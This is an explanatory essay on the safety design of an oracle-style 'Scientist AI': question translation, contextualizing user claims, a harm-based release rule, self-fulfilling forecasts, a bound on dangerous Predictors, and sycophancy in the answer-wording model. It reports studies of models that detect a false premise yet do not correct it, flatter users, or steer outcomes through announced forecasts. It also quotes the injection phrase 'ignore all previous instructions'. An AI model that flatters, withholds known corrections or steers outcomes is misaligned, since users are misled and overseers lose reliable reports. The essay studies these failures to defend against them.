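The last two rows partly measure how well the models follow instructions, since the user has asked for one-sided writing. The tentative wording is closer to the bakery message, and it lowered accuracy by between 5 and 10 points. On true claims, accuracy generally rose as the presupposition became stronger, so the models were shifting towards the user's view rather than becoming less accurate overall. All three models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

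### Leaving out the question she needed

The oracle gives probabilities only for the queries it receives. Suppose a user asks about a bakery she wants to run, and there is a 0.3 chance that she will run out of savings within a year. If the translator queries the oracle only about whether the bakery will survive and what it will pay, she will never see that number, however accurate the other probabilities are.

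Omission can also affect the context x. Suppose she mentions that her landlord has promised to keep the rent low and that he is selling the building. A translator that records only the promise leaves r at 0.5 and gets the answer 0.20. Recording both remarks might lower r to 0.2, which would give 0.2 × 0.35 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.11. In both cases, every record is true and correctly attributed to her.

A narrow instruction may be enough to make a translator leave things out, even if it was never trained to flatter. In *Knowing but Not Correcting*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 300 false premises, first alone and then inside routine tasks that discouraged unrequested commentary. GPT-5.1 corrected 96.3% of the premises when they stood alone but only 10.0% inside a task. Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from 99.0% to 68.3%, and Qwen3.5-Plus, which held up best, from 98.7% to 79.7%. The researchers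 tried up to ten task framings per premise, and the median number needed to make a model comply ranged from one to four. The figures therefore probably reflect several attempts, and a single attempt might suppress fewer corrections.

They also examined the internal activity of a smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B. Its internal measures of surprise at the false text were much the same in both conditions, which suggests that it detected the error but did not report it in its output. An instruction such as "Turn this message into true-or-false statements and output nothing else" could have the same effect on a translator.

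Ordinary code could help find false claims and overlooked problems in a user's message. The scaffold could query the oracle separately about whether each claim in the message is true. For decisions about jobs and money, it could also work through a fixed list of questions about savings, debts and whether the user could reverse the decision, though the list would catch only the problems its writers had thought of.

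Checking claims makes some answers worse if the checker is weak. *Don't `Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (2026) finds that methods which fact-check a question's presuppositions tend to reject those they cannot prove, and so give worse answers to ordinary questions whose presuppositions are true. An oracle has an advantage here because it can return 0.5 for the landlord's promise instead of rejecting it. The scaffold would lose that advantage if it treated every claim below 0.9 as false.

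### Recording the user's words as something she said

The designers address this problem by passing incoming text through contextualization before it reaches the Predictor. In LawZero's example, a message containing "ignore all previous instructions" reaches the Predictor only as the fact that someone wrote those words. The phrase "I believe" should have no special effect either. The claim about the rent would always enter x as something the user said, and the oracle would return 0.20.

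LawZero adds that this needs more study. Bengio and colleagues require contextualization only for training data, and their analysis excludes adversarial queries and prompt injection (text that someone plants to hijack a system). Even perfect contextualization of users' messages would only stop claims from passing as facts. The translator could still choose a statement about survival over one about salary, or leave out her savings.

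The obvious candidate for contextualizing free text is also a language model trained on human writing. Bengio and colleagues expect rare errors in contextualization and propose handling them with data-quality checks and more abstention. A rare error probably matters much less in training than in use. One mislabelled record among billions should barely change the Predictor's outputs, but a user's query may contain only three records, and mislabelling the one about the rent changes the answer from 0.20 to 0.35.

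A Stanford team led by James Zou and Mirac Suzgun used 13,000 questions to test whether 24 language models can keep a person's beliefs separate from facts. Stanford's *Why AI still struggles to tell fact from belief* (2025) gives the example of a user who tells ChatGPT that he believes humans use only 10% of their brains, then asks what fraction he believes they use. ChatGPT explains that the idea is a myth instead of answering 10%. *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact*, the team's paper in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, reports that false beliefs stated in the first person reduced GPT-4o's accuracy from 98.2% to 64.4% and DeepSeek R1's from over 90% to 14.4%. The 2024 preprint, *Belief in the Machine* by Suzgun, Gur and colleagues, reports that models scored 54.4% on first-person belief tasks and 80.7% on third-person ones.

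In this example, ChatGPT corrects the user when it should report what he believes, which is almost the opposite of flattery. The same mistake would still make a contextualizer unreliable, since it might replace "The user said that the rent will stay low" with a remark about how rents usually rise. The models in these tests are now old, and developers could train a contextualizer specifically for this job.

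They could also have code, rather than the language model, put the whole message in quotation marks after "The user wrote", which would keep every claim attributed to her. But the translator would still have to write y, and the oracle would have to infer what she meant from the quotation.

### Rewriting assertions as neutral questions

Another defence is to remove the user's opinion from the wording before a model answers. Dubois, Ududec and colleagues (2026) tested this at the UK AI Security Institute in *Ask Don't Tell*, using GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They took 40 debatable yes-or-no questions about hobbies, relationships, mental health and medicine and turned each into ten assertions, for 440 prompts in all. Two language models graded the replies for sycophancy on a scale from 0 to 15. Replies to the questions scored close to zero, and replies to the assertions scored 24 percentage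 points higher. "I am convinced" produced more sycophancy than "I believe", which produced more than a plain assertion.

They then compared ways of reducing the effect. In the version most like a question translator, one model rewrote the assertion as a question and a separate model answered that question. The estimates below come from a statistical model of the scores and are on a log-odds scale, where lower values mean less sycophancy.

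| Treatment of the user's assertion | Estimate |
|---|---|
| None | 1.13 |
| Instruction not to be sycophantic | 0.51 |
| The answering model rewrites it as a question first | 0.16 |
| A separate model rewrites it as a question | −0.55 |

This is encouraging for a design with a separate translator. In another comparison, changing "I believe" to "The user believes" lowered the estimate only from 1.42 to 1.19, less than the plain instruction did. The new wording resembles a communication act, so labelling a claim as the user's own does little to protect an ordinary language model. To resist such claims, the Predictor will have to learn in training what the label means.

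The study is limited evidence for translators. Its questions had no correct answers, so it could not show that rewriting makes replies more accurate. The prompts were synthetic, each conversation lasted one turn, and most scores were low even without treatment. Dubois and colleagues also warn that automatic rewriting could subtly change what the user meant. If a translator turned the bakery message into "Is opening a bakery a good idea?", it would leave out that she is about to give up her wages.

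It is also hard to tell which question is neutral. Parikh used three wordings with no leading cue. Models agreed 48% of the time with "Is Luna the better choice?", 31% when the message also named the other option, and 71% with "Should I go with Luna?" Yes can be the right answer to the last question for both names, because either might be good enough. A translator could therefore favour the user's plan by choosing among questions that a reviewer would accept as neutral.

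A better test might be to reverse the user's hope and see what changes. *SWAY* (Bhalla and Gligorić, 2026) measures sycophancy by comparing a model's agreement when the wording pushes towards a claim with its agreement when the wording pushes against it. In six models, sycophancy increased as the wording expressed more commitment. Telling the models not to be sycophantic helped moderately and sometimes backfired. Asking them to consider how they would answer if the user had suggested the opposite brought sycophancy close to zero, and they still responded to real evidence.

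A scaffold could apply the same idea to the translator by having it write one statement from the original message and another from a copy that ends "it'll never work out, will it?" Both statements should concern the same outcome. If one is about survival and the other about salary, the scaffold can show her both, with 0.55 beside the first and 0.20 beside the second.

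## Deciding whether to release a probability

After the oracle returns a number for the translator's query, the scaffold must decide whether to show it to the user. In LawZero's example of a number to withhold, a user lists some steps and asks how likely they are to yield at least 5 grams of a deadly toxin, and the Predictor Q gives a probability of 55%. This number could help a poisoner even though it contains no recipe, because they could enter one set of steps after another and try the one with the highest probability.

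### The release rule

The designers first name a harmful event H, such as "Someone is poisoned with a home-made toxin". The scaffold then has Q estimate the probability of H twice, once supposing that the scaffold releases the number q and once supposing that it abstains. Bengio and colleagues compare the two estimates in log-odds, where logit p = ln(p/(1−p)):

Δrel = [logit Q(H | c, do(Q̃(y | x) = q)) − logit Q(H | c, do(Q̃(y | x) = noprediction))]₊

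Here Q̃(y | x) is the value that the scaffold releases, and c is the context at the time, which may include earlier queries. The plus sign turns any negative difference into zero. The guardrailed Predictor, written γ_Q, then follows a simple rule with a threshold α:

γ_Q(y | x) = noprediction if Δrel ≥ α, and q otherwise.

In the toxin example, LawZero supposes that releasing the 55% would lead to harm with a probability of 30%, but gives no figure for abstaining. Suppose that figure is 1%. The increase is then

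ln(0.30/0.70) − ln(0.01/0.99) = −0.85 + 4.60 = 3.75,

which means that the release multiplies the odds of harm by about 42. With α set at 0.5, which tolerates multiplying the odds by up to about 1.65, the scaffold abstains.

The result depends heavily on the assumed 1% baseline. If people were already making such toxins from published recipes and the baseline were 25%, the increase would be only 0.25 and the scaffold would release the probability, even though the predicted risk of harm was 30%. Bengio and colleagues intend this because they want to measure only the risk that the release adds.

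Log-odds also make the rule much stricter about rare harms than common ones. An answer that doubled a one-in-a-million risk would add 0.69 to the log-odds, so the scaffold would withhold it. The scaffold would release the answer that raised a risk from 25% to 30%, although that answer adds 50,000 times as much probability. That may be sensible for catastrophes, but designers who care about common harms would probably want an absolute limit too. To avoid infinite log-odds, Bengio and colleagues also clip probabilities that come very close to 0 or 1, so the rule ignores any change entirely below the lower cut-off.

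### When abstaining is not safe

The rule treats abstaining as the cautious option. Bengio and colleagues say this assumes that nothing happens if the system stays silent, and that settings where silence is risky need a separate analysis of the threshold.

Suppose a cleaner asks whether mixing two products in a closed bathroom would produce a deadly gas. A poisoner might ask the same question in the same words. If H is "Someone deliberately makes a poison gas", an answer can only add to the risk, and the cleaner's safety is left out of the calculation. If H is "Someone is poisoned", Q has to reflect both the cleaners an answer would protect and the poisoners it would help. If the protection is the larger effect, the difference is negative, the plus sign turns it into zero, and the probability is released.

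Choosing H is therefore an important moral decision that the designers must make. Bengio and colleagues concede that specifying harm well enough to withstand optimisation would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself. They argue that H can be imperfect here because it affects only the guardrail and the safety analysis, and Q never learns to pursue or avoid it. That is a good reason to expect that a badly chosen H would not corrupt the oracle, but it would still lead to bad decisions about what to release.

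### Predictions that make themselves true

Estimating the effect of a release raises another difficulty, because the announcement can change the very thing that the oracle is predicting. Suppose that a bank's depositors follow the oracle's forecasts. If it announces a probability below 50% that there will be a run on the bank this month, most of them stay calm and the chance of a run is 0.05. If it announces 50% or more, they hurry to withdraw their money and the chance is 0.95. (All the figures about the bank are invented.)

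Bengio and colleagues require a released number to remain the oracle's estimate once the oracle takes the release into account:

q = Q(y | x, do(Q̃(y | x) = q)).

Only announcements of 0.05 and 0.95 pass this test. Announcing 0.30 fails because the chance of a run would then be 0.05, and announcing 0.60 fails because the chance would then be 0.95.

The two forecasts are equally accurate in expectation. Each has an expected Brier score of 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475, and each would be perfectly calibrated over many such banks. But a run is nineteen times as likely after an announcement of 95% as after one of 5%, so whoever or whatever picks the number largely decides whether there will be a run.

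A programmer could easily make this decision by accident. An obvious way to find a consistent number is to start with a guess, have Q predict the probability of a run if that guess were announced, use the prediction as the next guess, and repeat until the number stops changing. This procedure ends at 0.05 if it starts from 0.10, but at 0.95 if it starts from 0.60. A programmer who picked the starting value for convenience would therefore also be choosing between a calm month and a probable run.

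Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, gives the example of a founder who asks how likely her startup is to succeed, knowing that her investors will also read the answer. Any of 0.1, 0.8 or 0.9 would become correct if announced. Heitzig argues that an oracle that picks one of them makes a decision about the founder's world that nothing in her question justifies, and that a capable system could learn to use this freedom to bring about outcomes it favoured.

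In the Scientist AI, the Predictor estimates what would follow from each possible announcement, and the scaffold, not the Predictor, picks one. This choice must also follow explicit, audited criteria, because otherwise the hidden steering that Bengio and colleagues removed from Q could return in the code around it. Bengio and colleagues allow criteria such as calibration on the training data, the size of any remaining inconsistency, and a preference for the number with the lower predicted probability of H.

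The scaffold cannot use calibration or consistency to choose between 0.05 and 0.95, so it has to choose by predicted harm. If H includes bank runs, it announces 0.05. But suppose the bank is insolvent and its owners are hiding the losses. A calm month would then give them time to take deposits from more people, and a scaffold that always chose calm would help them do it. An audit can show that the scaffold followed its criterion, but not that the criterion was good.

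The release rule gives some further protection. Suppose the chance of a run is 0.10 if the oracle announces nothing. Releasing 0.95 would then raise the log-odds by 5.14, so the scaffold would abstain, while releasing 0.05 would lower them. However, depositors may notice that the oracle publishes only reassuring forecasts, and they would then treat "noprediction" as a warning. If abstaining led to a run with probability 0.95, releasing 0.95 would not add to the risk, and the rule would allow the release.

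### When no announcement is right

Some forecasts make themselves false, in which case there may be no probability that would still be accurate after its release. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) describes a government that imposes social distancing whenever the forecast probability of many Covid-19 cases exceeds 0.5. In the paper's simplified version, many cases occur exactly when there is no distancing, so a forecast above 0.5 is followed by few cases and a forecast of 0.5 or less by many.

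Bengio and colleagues would have the scaffold release a number that is as close to consistent as possible. In this example that number is 0.5, which is still off by 0.5 because the outcome in many cases is certain once 0.5 is released.

Publishing a forecast can prompt a reaction that makes the forecast wrong. Boeken and colleagues avoid this by forecasting the outcome separately for each possible reaction. For example, if the probability of many cases is 0 with distancing and 1 without it, both numbers remain correct whatever the government does after reading them. This works if the forecast affects the outcome only through the reaction, and if no hidden factor influences both the reaction and the outcome.

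The method would help a regulator who wanted to know whether the bank would survive a given level of withdrawals, but not a depositor who wanted to know whether there will be a run. A run consists of the depositors' reactions, so asking how likely one is if everybody withdraws their money leaves nothing to forecast.

Boeken and colleagues also prove that standard scoring rules generally fail to reward correct forecasts in such settings, even when the forecasts are conditional. The forecaster is scored only on the reaction that occurs, and the forecast influences which reaction that is. This result supports the Scientist AI's ban on training on the outcomes of released answers.

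### Reporting a range

Heitzig's own remedy is to report a set of probabilities. Whichever part of the set readers act on, the resulting probability must lie in the set, and every value in the set must be able to arise in this way. A theorem about ordered sets guarantees that a smallest such set exists, so the oracle has nothing to choose.

For the bank, the calculation starts from the chance of a run when the oracle announces nothing, which is 0.10. Announcing 0.10, or any number between 0.05 and 0.10, would lower that chance to 0.05. If depositors who hear a range react as they would to some number inside it, the version of the method that reports intervals gives 0.05 to 0.10.

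The answer still depends on where the calculation starts. If the chance without an announcement had been 0.60, the interval would have been 0.60 to 0.95. Heitzig also offers a variant that includes every consistent value, but for the bank it runs from 0.05 to 0.95, which would be nearly useless to a depositor. He calls the choice between the two versions "a real modelling decision". Designers would make this choice once, in advance, for all questions, which is much easier to audit than a separate choice for each answer. However, a scaffold that follows Bengio and colleagues' definitions releases a single number or none, so it would need a new output format to report a range.

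### Scoring only the answers that nobody reads

An older proposal removes the oracle's reason to influence its readers. In the counterfactual oracle of Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, a random event occasionally erases an answer before anyone sees it. An automatic system then waits for the outcome and scores the hidden answer. In all other cases the oracle shuts down with a reward of zero before people read what it wrote. Its reward is

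R = I_E S(F, o),

where o is its answer, F is the quantity in question, S is a scoring rule that honest estimates maximise, and I_E is 1 if the erasure happens and 0 otherwise. Manipulating readers earns the oracle nothing, because it receives no reward when there are readers. Its best strategy is to report what it expects to happen if nobody sees the answer.

The drawback is that people want to know what will happen once they have read the answer. Heitzig makes this objection to the simplest kind of counterfactual question, because anyone who has read the forecast knows that its premise is false. A counterfactual oracle would give the bank's depositors a 0.10 chance of a run, and the chance would fall to 0.05 once they read it.

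Armstrong and O'Rourke measured this kind of error in a small experiment, training a neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies whose investors and customers react to predictions. Suppose a company would make a profit of 6 if nobody read the prediction. If people read it, the profit becomes 70% of 6 plus 60% of the predicted profit. The network's error fell to zero on predictions that were erased before anyone read them, but not on published ones. For this company it would predict 6, and publishing that would make the profit 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8. The only consistent prediction is 10.5, since 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. Publishing 10.5 would make it correct by raising the profit 75% above what the company would otherwise make.

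The method also needs outcomes that a machine can check after an answer is erased. If doctors ask whether a treatment works and the answer is erased, they must still test the treatment. Otherwise, nothing rewards the oracle for predicting well.

Fornasiere and colleagues draw on this work, but in training they instead ask how probable an event would be if the Predictor were to output q. By asking this for many values of q, they hope to learn the effect of each possible announcement without rewarding the Predictor for any of them. They call accurate evaluation of these counterfactuals an open problem. One difficulty is that we can observe the result only of the announcement that someone actually made. Bengio and colleagues suggest creating toy cases of self-fulfilling predictions and adding the results to the training data, but it is unclear how well the lessons would carry over to a real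 bank.

### What the safety theorem covers

The release rule uses Q's own estimates of harm, so it would fail if Q systematically underestimated harm. Theorem 5.26 of the safety paper addresses the concern that training might produce such a Predictor.

Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor dangerous if deploying it behind the guardrail raises the log-odds of H by more than a limit, A_safe, compared with a system that always abstains. This limit covers the whole deployment, whereas α applies to one release at a time. They then sort all possible Predictors into loss bands, which are groups with nearly the same value of the training objective. The theorem says that, at every training step t,

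ν_t(dangerous) ≤ C_bad × R_shell.

The left side is the probability that training has produced a dangerous Predictor by step t. R_shell is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any loss band before training, when the Predictor is still random. C_bad is the largest factor by which training can raise that share within a band. If R_shell were one in a billion and C_bad were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million. If R_shell were 0.01 and C_bad were 200, the bound would be 2, which is useless because no probability exceeds 1.

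The proof is short. Within each band, the share of dangerous Predictors cannot exceed C_bad × R_shell, so the average over all bands cannot exceed it either. The proof mainly assumes that a finite C_bad exists and that training never reaches a kind of Predictor that had no chance of appearing at the start. The bound's usefulness then depends mostly on whether C_bad and R_shell are small, which the theorem doesn't establish.

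The argument for a small C_bad is that consequence-invariant training contains no signal pointing towards dangerous Predictors. The argument for a small R_shell is that serious harm takes many coordinated errors. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot, which would have to misjudge 100 exchanges with each of 100 users for such harm to occur. If one Predictor in a hundred made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share of Predictors making all 10,000 errors would be 0.01¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or 1 in 10²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

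They stress that this number is only illustrative and that the theorem does not assume independence. The caution is justified because a Predictor that underrated slow psychological harm in general might misjudge most of those exchanges for the same reason. Bengio and colleagues also acknowledge that dangerous Predictors could be much more common if the relevant errors barely affected the training loss. Researchers cannot compute either quantity directly. They could refute the claim that R_shell is small by finding many dangerous Predictors within a band, but they could not prove it by failing to find any.

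A further assumption is that the ideal posterior Pₙ would itself stay within A_safe behind the guardrail. The release rule does not guarantee this, because many small increases in risk could add up over a long deployment.

LawZero states that the argument addresses hidden goals in the Predictor, not deliberate misuse, one-off honest mistakes or agentic systems built on top of it. The guardrail is meant to stop the poisoner in the toxin example, but the theorem gives no bound on how often it will stop people like him. Fornasiere and colleagues accept that an AI without goals could still be misused, and say access to it will have to be restricted and regulated.

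The theorem does not cover honest mistakes, because it measures danger by Pₙ rather than by what actually happens. If the training data contained nothing about a new toxin, even a perfect approximation of Pₙ might rate the danger as low, in which case the scaffold would release the answer. For agentic systems, Bengio and colleagues say the scaffold would need a conservative default action.

### A paragraph is a different release

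In both the release rule and the theorem, the scaffold releases either a number or nothing. But the user of a chat product receives a paragraph, and reading a paragraph can have very different effects from reading a number.

Suppose the scaffold's final probability of a run on the bank is 0.05. If it releases only the number, the chance of a run falls from 0.10 to 0.05, so Δrel is zero and the number passes. A language model then writes: "A run is unlikely, at about 5%. But the people who get their money out first are the ones who don't lose it, so you may want to move yours today." Each sentence is defensible. But if thousands of depositors read the paragraph and rush to the bank, the chance of a run might be 0.95, an increase of 5.14 in log-odds from the original 0.10. A check on the number alone would not detect this increase.

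The accompanying paragraph also makes the number wrong. The scaffold chose 0.05 because it would remain correct after depositors read it, but they read it together with the paragraph. The scaffold would instead have to find a number that remains correct after people read it with that particular text.

The toxin example can fail in a similar way. Suppose the user's steps are flawed and Q assigns them a probability of 0.01. Releasing that number might do little harm, since it would mostly discourage the user. But a helpful language model might also explain that the second step uses the wrong solvent and name the right one. This would give the user the missing part of the recipe, even though the number alone would have passed the rule.

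The scaffold can also err by withholding a probability. A patient who asks whether she could safely stop taking a medicine might stop at once if she saw only the number 0.7, so the scaffold would withhold it. But a reply that gave the number, described the warning signs and told her to see her doctor first might be safer than giving no answer.

The natural fix is to write the reply first and check it as a whole. The scaffold would replace "release q" in the formula with "show the user this text" and compare the result with abstaining. Q can in principle answer such a query, because showing the text is another event with consequences. The same comparison could work for a chatbot's replies or an agent's actions. The check would have to cover the exact words the user sees, so the scaffold would have to repeat it if another model shortened or translated the reply afterwards.

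Even then, the rule blocks only what the designers have included in H. If H covers only poisonings and similar dangers, the rule allows "You're all set, enjoy the party!" as readily as "There is a 5% chance of rain." Designers could widen H to include cases where a user ends up believing that the probability is far from q. They would then have to decide how large a difference counts, and Q would have to predict what a particular reader will take "unlikely" to mean.

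## Flattery in the model that words the answer

Suppose the question translator has worked out that the user is asking about her income, and has sent the oracle the statement "The bakery pays the user at least her present salary in its third year." The oracle returns 0.20, the scaffold releases it, and the wording layer has to turn it into a reply. It could write either of these:

- "There is an 80% chance that the bakery will pay you less in its third year than you earn now. I would think hard before giving up a steady wage."
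- "You have a real one-in-five chance of matching your salary by the third year, and it takes courage to go after it."

A fact-checker would accept both replies as consistent with 0.20, but the first would probably make her hesitate to resign, while the second might encourage her to.

A probability specifies only how likely a statement is, so the same number can lead to many different replies. The wording layer can state the chance of success or of failure, use a figure or a word such as "unlikely", and include or omit a remark about courage or about steady wages.

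Even the choice between naming success and naming failure can change what a reader believes. Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, compare language models with averages from 20 older studies in which people put numbers on probability words. People's average figures for "unlikely" and "likely" add up to only 85%. So if readers take "you're unlikely to match your salary" to mean a chance of u%, they will take "you're likely to fall short" to mean an (85 − u)% chance of falling short, which leaves a (15 + u)% chance of matching it. The sentences look like mirror images, yet the one that names failure is 15 points more encouraging. (This assumes that readers give each word the same value whatever the event.)

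### A test that holds the number fixed

Let q be the oracle's output, U the user's characteristics, such as her hopes and her identity, and T the text of the reply. For a given statement, a wording layer that adds no user-dependent slant satisfies

I(T; U | q) = 0.

The left side is the mutual information between the reply and the user, which measures how much someone who knows q could learn about the user from the reply. In bits, it is

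I(T; U | q) = Σ p(t, u | q) log₂ [ p(t, u | q) / ( p(t | q) p(u | q) ) ],

where the sum runs over every reply t and every kind of user u. If all kinds of user receive each reply equally often, the fraction always equals 1, its logarithm is 0, and so is the sum.

Suppose half of the users are hopeful, half are doubtful, and the layer always writes one of the two bakery replies. If hopeful users get the encouraging reply 90% of the time and doubtful users get it 10% of the time, the mutual information is 0.53 bits, out of a maximum of 1. If both groups get it half the time, the mutual information is zero.

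Some dependence on the user is harmless. A French speaker should get a reply in French, and a child should get shorter words. If L is the user's language and reading level and V is their opinions and identity, the requirement becomes I(T; V | q, L) = 0. Facts that bear on the forecast, such as the user's rent, belong in the context x, so q already reflects them.

Nobody can calculate this quantity directly for free text, because almost every reply is unique. Instead, a tester can hold the statement and q fixed, change only the user's stated opinion or identity, and run the wording layer many times on each version. The tester then counts how often the replies give the figure, mention failure or encourage the plan. Replies to the same version also vary somewhat, so the tester needs to know how much variation is normal.

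The tester should also measure what readers come to believe. Volunteers who don't know which user a reply was for can read it and estimate the chance that the bakery will match her salary. If B is their estimate, then

slant = E[B | hopeful user, q] − E[B | doubtful user, q].

If readers averaged 0.35 after replies to hopeful users and 0.20 after replies to doubtful ones, the slant would be 0.15.

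Another check is to have someone guess from the replies alone which kind of user each reply was for. If there are equal numbers of both kinds and the guesser is right 80% of the time, the mutual information is at least 0.28 bits. The bound is 1 − H(e), where e is the error rate and H(e) = −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e). A guesser who does no better than chance proves little, because a more skilled one might succeed.

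The formula doesn't measure flattery that every user gets equally. A layer that praised every user's courage, for example, would have zero mutual information and zero slant. To catch this, the tester has to compare the readers' average estimate with q.

The same text can also leave different users with different beliefs. After reading "one in five", a hopeful user might put her chance at 0.30, and a doubtful user at 0.15. To bring both to 0.20, a layer would have to write differently for each, and would then fail the first test, I(T; U | q) = 0. That test is probably the safer requirement for most products, because a layer that has learned to adjust each user's beliefs towards q could also move them away from it.

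### What an ordinary language model brings with it

The simplest way to build a wording layer is to give an ordinary language model the user's message and the probability, and ask for a helpful reply. The layer then has that model's habits, including changing its answer when a user questions it. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) recounts the history of research on this habit. Laban and colleagues found that asking "are you sure?" changed 46% of answers, averaged over ten models and seven tasks. Sharma and colleagues (2023) traced reversals like these to training that rewarded agreeable answers over correct ones.

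The oracle doesn't flatter users, so it will return 0.20 again if the user writes back, "Are you sure? It feels higher than that." But the wording layer could reply, "You know your town better than any statistic does, so it may well be higher." A fixed-number test should therefore include at least one round of pushback.

Benchmarks for sycophancy measure different things. SycEval scripts objections of increasing strength, while ELEPHANT measures how far a model protects the user's self-image. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* criticises SycEval for changing the timing and the strength of the objection together, so it is hard to tell which one mattered. It also raises the concern that benchmarks usually rely on an automated judge that nobody has checked against human perceptions of sycophancy. A test of the wording layer can partly avoid this problem, because the right answer is known to be q and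 readers can report a number to compare with it.

In the existing experiment closest to the fixed-number test, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026, *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*) sent 102 models from 17 companies the same 60 opening messages. There were two messages for each of 30 decisions, such as how much of $3 to share with a stranger, and the two differed in which way the user was leaning. A language model then counted the arguments in each reply for and against the user's leaning.

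All 102 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 3.6 Flash, gave more arguments on average for the user's leaning than against it. The researchers found no significant trend since 2024, and varying the reasoning effort of three models changed the share of supporting arguments by only a few percentage points. In a closer look at GPT-4o and GPT-5.2, using a prompt designed to imitate ChatGPT, an argument was 23 percentage points more likely to appear in the first reply if it supported the user's leaning.

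These models had no probability from an oracle to report, so they could slant a reply through their choice of facts as well as their wording. A fixed probability would leave a model less room to do this, but a model that favours the user's side in nearly every kind of decision would probably still do so when given a probability such as 0.20.

The user's mood can also influence the answer through the number. A hopeful user asks whether the bakery will match her salary, and the oracle returns 0.20. A worried user asks whether it will pay her less than she earns now, and the oracle returns 0.80. Both numbers describe the same prospects. In *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) tested how much this difference matters. They wrote 240 scenarios about health, money, careers and legal disputes, stated the chance of success or the matching chance of failure, and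 asked seven models whether the person should go ahead.

The models' recommendation (yes, no or uncertain) changed with the framing in 32.4% of cases, but it went from yes to no in only 0.6%. In the most common change, a model was uncertain when given the chance of success and advised against the plan when given the chance of failure. The framing shifted the models' risk ratings most when the chance of success was 20%, by about half a point on a five-point scale, compared with only a tenth of a point when it was 80%. The bakery's 0.20 is therefore in the range where framing matters most.

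A user's distress may also affect the reply. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil, 2026) cites work by Jackson and colleagues which found that language models are less likely to explain a probability when the user's words sound anxious. In a wording layer, this would make the reply depend on U, since an anxious user would be less likely than a calm one to get an explanation of the same q.

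### What flattering replies do to people

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) contains the best-known experiments on people. The researchers first compared how 11 models of the GPT-4o generation and people responded to 11,587 requests and statements about things users had done or planned to do. The models affirmed the users' actions 49% more often than people did. These requests and statements included 2,000 Reddit posts whose writers the community had judged to be in the wrong, and the models affirmed the writer in 51% of them.

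Three experiments with 2,405 participants then measured the effects. In two of them, people imagined themselves in one of four conflicts and read a reply that either endorsed their behaviour or agreed with the community's criticism. In the third, people discussed a conflict from their own lives over eight turns with a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic model. The table shows how sycophantic replies changed people's ratings compared with non-sycophantic ones.

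| Experiment | Participants | Belief that they were right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, warm or machine-like style | 804 | +62% | −28% |
| Imagined conflict, reply attributed to a person or an AI | 801 | +43% | −21% |
| Live chat about a real conflict | 800 | +25% | −10% |

Neither the style of the reply nor telling people that it came from an AI made a significant difference to these ratings, but the effects were stronger among participants who saw the adviser as more objective. That is worrying for a product built around an oracle, because its makers would presumably advertise that its numbers come from a neutral source. Users might then extend their trust in the number to the sentence about courage that follows it. Cheng and colleagues measured how objective the adviser seemed but did not vary it, so this risk is plausible but not established.

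The experiments also changed much more than wording. One reply endorsed the person's behaviour and the other criticised it, and neither had to be consistent with a fixed probability. The figures therefore probably overstate the effect a wording layer could have when it must report a given number.

Conlon and Schwardmann reached a more reassuring result with 1,500 participants. For each of ten decisions, participants said which way they were leaning, then either decided alone or first talked to a chatbot for about three minutes. When they decided alone, people with opposite leanings made choices that were 1.03 standard deviations apart. After a chat with an ordinary, moderately sycophantic model, the gap was about 0.81. Of 249 researchers surveyed, 82% had predicted that the chatbot would push people further apart.

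For some of their decisions, the same participants talked to a model with an added instruction to help them feel confident in their leaning. The gap was then about 1.00, not significantly different from the gap with no chat. The extra flattery cancelled nearly all of the ordinary chat's moderating effect, but it did not drive people to extremes.

The two sets of results are compatible. The *Science* experiments compared a flattering AI with a critical one and had no group without AI advice. In both projects, people stayed closer to their original view when the AI flattered them more. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that readers learn something useful even from a slanted adviser, and that they discount the slant if they expect it. People who used AI less than once a week moderated their choices less, perhaps because they were less used to discounting the slant.

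For the bakery, this suggests that a flattering reply might leave the user no keener to resign than if she had never asked. But it could deprive her of most of the benefit of learning that her chance is only 0.20.

### Putting probabilities into words

A wording layer also has to choose words that mean roughly q to the reader. Cerda-Mardini and colleagues tested this step almost exactly as a scaffold would use it. They simulated another system's prediction, gave it to nine language models, and asked each to choose one of seven phrases from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain". The predictions concerned floods, cancer, drug reactions, gambling, restaurants and trips to see the aurora.

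GPT-5.4 always chose the same phrase for the same input, whatever the topic. Its phrases were off by an average of 0.08 from the probabilities experts assign to them, though some error is unavoidable with only seven phrases. The other models, most of them small, were off by 0.24 to 0.41 and tended to overstate the likelihood. Giving the models the exact probability instead of a list of samples did not help, so the difficulty lay in choosing the words.

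All nine models were much worse at describing how firm a prediction was. They mostly chose phrases such as "somewhat certain" and "somewhat uncertain", regardless of how much evidence there was. So a user who asked whether her 0.20 was based on thousands of similar bakeries or only a handful might get much the same answer either way.

Petridis and colleagues tested how well 19 models could put a number into words and then recover it. They gave each model a random number from 0 to 100, asked for a phrase that described it, and asked in a separate query what number the phrase meant. On average, GPT-5.5 missed by 4.5 points, Claude Opus 4.5 by 6.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 by 15 and Llama 3 8B by 28. A model that always answered "50" would miss by 25. If developers used a small model for the wording to save money, some small models would lose the oracle's number almost entirely.

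Readers can also misunderstand a model that is consistent with itself. The models in this study put "possible" at 51% on average, while people put it at about 37%. The models also gave "unlikely" and "improbable" higher values than people do, so a reader told that something is unlikely will tend to underestimate the chance the model meant. That error would discourage the bakery user rather than flatter them.

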